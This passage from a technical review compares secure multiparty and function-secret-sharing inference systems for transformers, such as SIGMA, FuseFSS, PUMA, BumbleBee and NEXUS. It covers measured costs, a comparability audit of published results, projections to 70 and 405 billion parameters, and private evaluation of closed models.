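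Gupta and colleagues compared SIGMA with 32-bit floating-point inference on 13 combinations of models and tasks, without retraining any model. The largest drop in accuracy was 0.73 percentage points, or three answers, for the smallest BERT model on a test with 408 examples. BERT-Base gained 2.94 points on the same test, so differences of this size are probably noise. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, Llama2-7B scored 69.92% with SIGMA and 70.17% with floating point, while Llama2-13B scored 72.99% and 73.14%.

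### Fewer rounds and a common recipe

Finding the largest score in each row remains a bottleneck. SIGMA compares scores in pairs, which takes 14 rounds for 128 scores and more for longer rows. SHAFT (2025) instead clips the scores to a fixed range and computes softmax in the same number of rounds for any row length. SHAFT reports 25–41% less communication than SIGMA at about the same running time. Ma, Li and Schmid (*FuseFSS*, 2026) tried to run SHAFT on GPT-2, but its GPU code was incompatible with their machines.

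In SIGMA, every function has its own hand-designed protocol, with its own corrections for values that wrap around the ring. FuseFSS is a compiler that generates these protocols from a short description of the function, which lists the intervals, a low-degree polynomial for each interval, and any comparisons the function needs.

The compiler turns every such function into two FSS evaluations on the masked input. One returns shares of all the comparison results, and the other returns shares of the coefficients for the interval containing the hidden input. The parties then evaluate a single polynomial with these hidden coefficients. With PUMA's method, they would evaluate the polynomial for every interval and then select one result.

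Adding a mask shifts all the intervals around the ring, which may split one of them between the top and the bottom. If the keys were longer when this happened, their length would leak information about the mask, and so about the hidden number. FuseFSS prevents this by padding all keys for a function to the same length. In a test with GeLU, padding raised the time for one evaluation step from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

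FuseFSS handles only functions of a single number, so it does not cover softmax's search for the maximum. In BERT-Base, the exponentials and reciprocals took 223 of the 356 milliseconds that SIGMA spent on softmax. FuseFSS cut that to 49 milliseconds, but the search for the maximum still took 77, nearly half of the remaining softmax time. Accuracy was at most 0.25 points below that of plaintext inference on all 13 tests. Ma and colleagues assume by default that the model's weights are public, although their protocols for nonlinear functions also work when the weights are secret.

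### How much of the running time these functions take

Papers on secure inference commonly say that nonlinear functions account for most of the overhead. Pang and colleagues, for example, cite a share of about 75% for Iron. Measurements by Gupta and colleagues suggest that the share depends heavily on the system and the model. The table shows the time they measured for each function as a share of total inference time, with inputs of 128 tokens.

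| System and model | Softmax | GeLU or SiLU | Normalization | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen, BERT-Base | 35% | 21% | 20% | 76% |
| SIGMA, BERT-Base | 23% | 15% | 11% | 49% |
| SIGMA, Llama2-7B | 6% | 10% | 6% | 23% |
| SIGMA, Llama2-13B | 5% | 10% | 6% | 21% |

(The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The claim holds for CrypTen with BERT-Base, but not for SIGMA with the Llama models. Better protocols explain the drop from 76% to 49%, and the further drop to 23% comes mainly from model size. If a model's vectors become five times as long, each layer needs about five times as many activations but about 25 times as many multiplications by weights. Better approximations of the nonlinear functions therefore help large models less. Even if these functions took no time, SIGMA would run Llama2-7B only about 1.3 times as fast, whereas CrypTen would run BERT-Base about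 four times as fast.

The share of runtime spent on nonlinear functions also depends on whether truncation is counted among them. In their own timing of SIGMA on BERT-Base, Ma and colleagues attribute 56% to nonlinear functions and truncation together. Their figures give 44% without truncation.

Longer prompts raise the share again, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of prompt length. Rathee and colleagues found that with 2,048 tokens, operations other than addition and multiplication took more than 88% of the time in both the three-party and dealer settings. That figure includes truncation, and their dealer-based system was CrypTen, not SIGMA.

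With only two parties and homomorphic encryption, by contrast, multiplications can take most of the time. Rathee and colleagues found that they took 92% of it on a fast local network, for a model with three billion parameters and a prompt of 64 tokens. The other operations still produced 72.5% of the traffic, so they would matter more on a slow connection. With three parties or a dealer, multiplications also take most of the time once the model has processed the prompt and is generating its answer token by token.

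## Measured costs for BERT and LLaMA, and projections to frontier scale

The table shows published figures for one run of BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters, and for one output token from LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The BERT-Base figures for BOLT, PUMA and BumbleBee come from Lu and colleagues, who ran all three on their own machines. Each system's developers reported the other figures.

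| Model | System | Parties | Network | Input | What is counted | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | BOLT (2024) | 2 | 1 Gbps | 128 tokens | Whole run | 533 s | 59.6 GB |
| BERT-Base | PUMA (2023) | 3 | 1 Gbps | 128 tokens | Whole run | 131 s | 10.8 GB |
| BERT-Base | BumbleBee (2025) | 2 | 1 Gbps | 128 tokens | Whole run | 153 s | 6.4 GB |
| BERT-Base | SIGMA (2024) | 2 and a dealer | 9.4 Gbps | 128 tokens | Online phase | 1.7 s | 1.0 GB |
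| LLaMA-7B | PUMA (2023) | 3 | 20 Gbps | 8 tokens | Whole run | 200 s | 1.8 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | BumbleBee (2025) | 2 | 1 Gbps | 8 tokens | Whole run | 478 s | 6.3 GB |
| Llama2-7B | SIGMA (2024) | 2 and a dealer | 9.4 Gbps | 128 tokens | Online phase | 23 s | 12.1 GB |
| Llama2-13B | SIGMA (2024) | 2 and a dealer | 9.4 Gbps | 128 tokens | Online phase | 38 s | 18.9 GB |

SIGMA's rows exclude the keys the dealer sends before each query. Gupta and colleagues report that these keys take up 16.8 GB per query for BERT-Base, 255 GB for Llama2-7B and 419 GB for Llama2-13B.

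FuseFSS has since improved on SIGMA. On newer GPUs, Ma and colleagues measured 1.61 seconds for BERT-Base with SIGMA and 1.15 seconds with FuseFSS, which also reduced the key size from 18.1 to 13.7 GB. Across five BERT and GPT models, FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA. On a slow connection of 400 MB per second with a 4-millisecond delay, the projected times are 11.1 seconds for SIGMA and 9.9 seconds for FuseFSS, a speedup of only 1.12.

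### Why the figures do not form a ranking

SIGMA's online phase, which makes it look by far the fastest, is a small part of its total time. For Llama2-7B, the dealer takes 20 seconds to generate the keys and 217 seconds to send them. With the 23 seconds online, the total is 261 seconds. Sending the keys takes even longer on a slower network. Lu and colleagues estimate that at 1 Gbps, SIGMA would need about 4 minutes and 34 GB for BERT-Base, which would make it slower than BumbleBee. They count the keys twice because each of the two servers needs its own set.

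Whether to count the time spent transferring keys depends on how people use the system. If a hospital sends a few queries a day, the keys can arrive overnight and a doctor waits only 23 seconds. A busy service has no idle time for this, and over a 9.4 Gbps link its server can receive keys for only one Llama2-7B query every 217 seconds, so a faster online phase would not let it answer more queries.

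Input length also distorts the comparison, because the SIGMA runs process 128 tokens and the LLaMA runs of PUMA and BumbleBee process eight. When Gupta and colleagues increased GPT-2's input from 128 to 1,024 tokens, SIGMA's online time rose from 1.5 to 21.4 seconds and its traffic from 0.8 to 16 GB. An input eight times as long took 14 times as long to process and produced 19 times as much traffic.

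Network speed can change which of two systems is faster. For GPT-2 with 64 input tokens, Lu and colleagues measured 1.20 minutes for PUMA and 1.48 for BumbleBee at 1 Gbps. At 400 Mbps, PUMA took 2.42 minutes and BumbleBee 2.05, because BumbleBee sends about a third as much data. SIGMA's time for Llama2-13B rises from 38 seconds to 8.3 minutes on a 305 Mbps connection with a ping time of 60 milliseconds.

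The systems also differ in hardware and trust assumptions. SIGMA ran on GPUs, which make it up to ten times as fast as it is on CPUs, while PUMA and BumbleBee ran only on CPUs. PUMA and SIGMA also assume that certain parties do not collude, an assumption BumbleBee and BOLT do not need.

The overhead relative to plaintext inference also depends on whether we count the time for generating and sending keys. Gupta and colleagues report that a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA takes 0.37 seconds to run unprotected and 73 times as long with SIGMA. If we add that time, the slowdown is about 700 times.

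### One comparable pair in 1,891

Das and colleagues checked how many published results can be compared directly. They compared all 1,891 pairs of the 62 systems they examined on eight criteria: what the system protects, whom the user must trust, the type of model, how closely the secure version follows the original, which costs the paper counts, whether it averages over a batch, the network, and whether it reports enough detail.

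Only 395 pairs used the same type of model. Of these, 277 also treated the model with the same fidelity, and 58 of those also matched in trust, privacy and cost accounting. One pair, NEXUS and Euston, passed all eight checks. Both run the model under homomorphic encryption, and they passed because one is a deliberate reimplementation of the other, but they differ on whether to include the user's own preparation in the running time.

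This test is strict because a pair fails if either paper omits a detail. Treating every missing detail as a match would raise the number of comparable pairs from 1 to 93, which is still only 5%. For example, BOLT and BumbleBee fail because BOLT does not state whether its cost is an average over a batch and BumbleBee gives rounds only for individual components, even though Lu and colleagues ran both on the same kind of machine. The audit therefore shows that the conditions behind headline figures from separate papers rarely match, but it does not rule out fair comparisons.

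The exact count also depends on judgments about each paper. Das and colleagues had a language model read the papers independently. It agreed with their description of the parties in 63% of papers and of the model's fidelity in 74%. The checks that exclude the most pairs depend partly on these two properties. After reviewing the disagreements, they corrected 4% of all entries, so the large number of mismatches is unlikely to be an error.

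Running many systems under the same conditions avoids much of this problem. In *SoK*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier systems could be reproduced and re-ran representative ones in standard configurations. They used the results to develop a guideline for choosing among trade-offs in different deployment settings.

### Projections for 70 and 405 billion parameters

The largest model that a conventional system protects grew from 0.34 billion parameters with Iron in 2022 to 7 billion with PUMA in 2023 and 13 billion with SIGMA in 2024. According to Das and colleagues, it has not grown since. Systems from 2025 and 2026 run models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, counting only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Unprotected models have meanwhile passed a trillion parameters. SIGMA's result depends on a dealer and covers only the online phase, so the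 gap is wider for anyone who rejects a dealer.

To estimate the cost of larger models, Das and colleagues fit a power law, cost = k × P^β, where P is the number of parameters and k is a constant. With β = 1, a model twice as large costs twice as much. For SIGMA's keys, the measurements give β = 0.72, so doubling the model multiplies the keys by about 1.65. Starting from the 419 GB for Llama2-13B, a model with 70 billion parameters needs

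419 GB × (70/13)^0.72 ≈ 419 GB × 3.36 ≈ 1.4 TB

PUMA and BumbleBee each report only one measurement on a large model, so Das and colleagues scale their times in proportion to model size. PUMA took 164 seconds to generate the second token of LLaMA-7B, so by this scaling a model ten times larger would take about 27 minutes.

| Type of system | Starting point | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
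| SIGMA, online time | 38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| SIGMA, keys per query | 419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS, average over 32 queries | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS, single query | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

All times are for one token. NEXUS avoids the repeated exchanges of the other systems, but it is fast only when it processes many queries together.

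Das and colleagues start the BumbleBee row from 832 seconds, which is too high. That figure probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, and the published version reports 478 seconds. Starting from 478 seconds, the same calculation gives 1.3 hours for 70 billion parameters and 7.7 hours for 405 billion.

The projected times for SIGMA may be too low because the fit includes models as small as 124 million parameters. Matrix multiplications account for a larger share of the work in large models, and the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If the whole online time grew in that proportion from Llama2-13B onwards, it would reach 202 seconds at 70 billion parameters and about 20 minutes at 405 billion.

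Das and colleagues tested the power law by fitting it to SIGMA's smaller models and predicting the results for Llama2-13B. The predictions were within 8% for time, 3% for traffic and 6% for key size. But Llama2-13B is less than twice the size of the largest model in the fit, whereas models with 70 and 405 billion parameters are 5 and 31 times the size of the largest model measured. Das and colleagues also note that a power law cannot predict sudden changes, such as running out of memory. SIGMA's test machines had 1 TB of memory each, less than the 1.4 TB of keys for a single query at 70 billion parameters. The parties would have to load the keys in pieces, which could add time that no existing measurement includes.

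Faster chips would not remove the network delays. Das and colleagues project 18 to 58 GB of traffic per token at 70 billion parameters, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100 Mbps connection. SIGMA's keys would take another 20 minutes to transfer, even at 9.4 Gbps. BumbleBee has the lowest traffic, at 18 GB, but its computation takes far longer than SIGMA's.

Das and colleagues conclude that private inference at 70 billion parameters takes three to five orders of magnitude longer than plaintext inference. This is a much larger slowdown than the factor of 73 that Gupta and colleagues give for SIGMA, partly because the baselines differ. Gupta and colleagues compare two runs over a whole prompt, whereas Das and colleagues compare private inference with a GPU server that generates a token in tens of milliseconds. Generating a token after the first requires much less computation than processing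 a long prompt, so SIGMA could also take less time for later tokens than the table suggests.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. Each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. CryptoMoE (2025) protects a model of this kind that has 16.4 billion parameters but uses about 2.8 billion for any one token, so Das and colleagues list it separately from the 13-billion-parameter record.

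In plaintext, a mixture-of-experts model saves work by skipping the experts that the router does not choose. When the parties compute on secret shares, openly skipping experts would reveal the router's choice, which depends on the user's text. Running every expert hides the choice but no longer saves work. As a compromise, the parties can give each expert a fixed number of tokens, so that its workload reveals nothing. They then need extra steps to move tokens to the right expert in secret, and the fixed limits may leave some tokens without their preferred expert.

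This makes it unclear which parameter count to put into the power law. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, SIGMA's exponent gives 0.8 TB of keys per query if only the active parameters count and 9.6 TB if all of them do. The true size would probably lie in between, depending on how efficiently the parties can hide the router's choice, but projections from dense models can't determine where.

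### Testing a closed model with secret questions

An outside evaluator, the kind of user for whom Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, can accommodate some of these overheads. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of about 128 tokens, each with a one-token answer, and the model has 70 billion parameters. At 115 seconds per question, the online phase of a SIGMA-type system takes about 32 hours, which would be acceptable for an audit.

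The keys are the harder part because each server needs 1.4 TB of them per question, or 1.4 petabytes in total, which takes about two weeks to receive at 9.4 Gbps. More machines and faster links would shorten this, as would asking fewer questions. With 100 questions, the online phase takes about three hours and each server receives 140 TB of keys. However, the maximum standard error of the model's score rises from 1.6 to 5 percentage points, which may hide the difference the evaluator is looking for.

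Other types of system avoid the keys but take longer. By the projections above, 1,000 tokens would take 19 days with a PUMA-type system and 96 days with a BumbleBee-type one, or about 55 days if projected from BumbleBee's published time. Both projections start from eight-token prompts, which are too short for most test questions. An evaluator has all the questions ready at the start, so a system like NEXUS can benefit from batching. With batches of 32, such a system would take a little over five days and need no dealer.

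Long answers are a much bigger obstacle. Tests of reasoning or programming often need a thousand tokens or more per answer. At 27 minutes per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 19 days, the same time as the whole multiple-choice test. The parties can't ordinarily generate these tokens in parallel, because each depends on the ones before it. At this scale, current protocols suit tests with very short answers, such as multiple choice or classification, but are impractical for watching a model work through a long task.

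### Running larger models with weaker protection

FLUTE (2026) uses function secret sharing and reaches 70 billion parameters by encrypting only part of the transformer. Das and colleagues do not count it towards the 13-billion-parameter record because its protection is weaker. Partial encryption reduces the work, but the unencrypted part may reveal something about the input, as it can in split models.

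Another option is to hide only the prompt and make the weights public, as Ma and colleagues assume by default for FuseFSS. This suits a user who wants to run an open model on rented servers without revealing the prompt. It does not help an evaluator who wants to test a closed model, since the provider would have to publish the weights.

Trusted hardware can keep both the weights and the questions secret without computing on shares. The DFA proposal uses protected modules only to generate keys, but a larger protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, can run the whole model. After both sides had checked the program, the provider would load the weights and the evaluator would load the questions. The model runs on ordinary numbers, so it needs no function keys or rounds of messages between parties. This makes long answers and very large models far more practical, provided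 the protected area has enough memory. As with DFA, both sides must trust the hardware and whoever has physical access to it.
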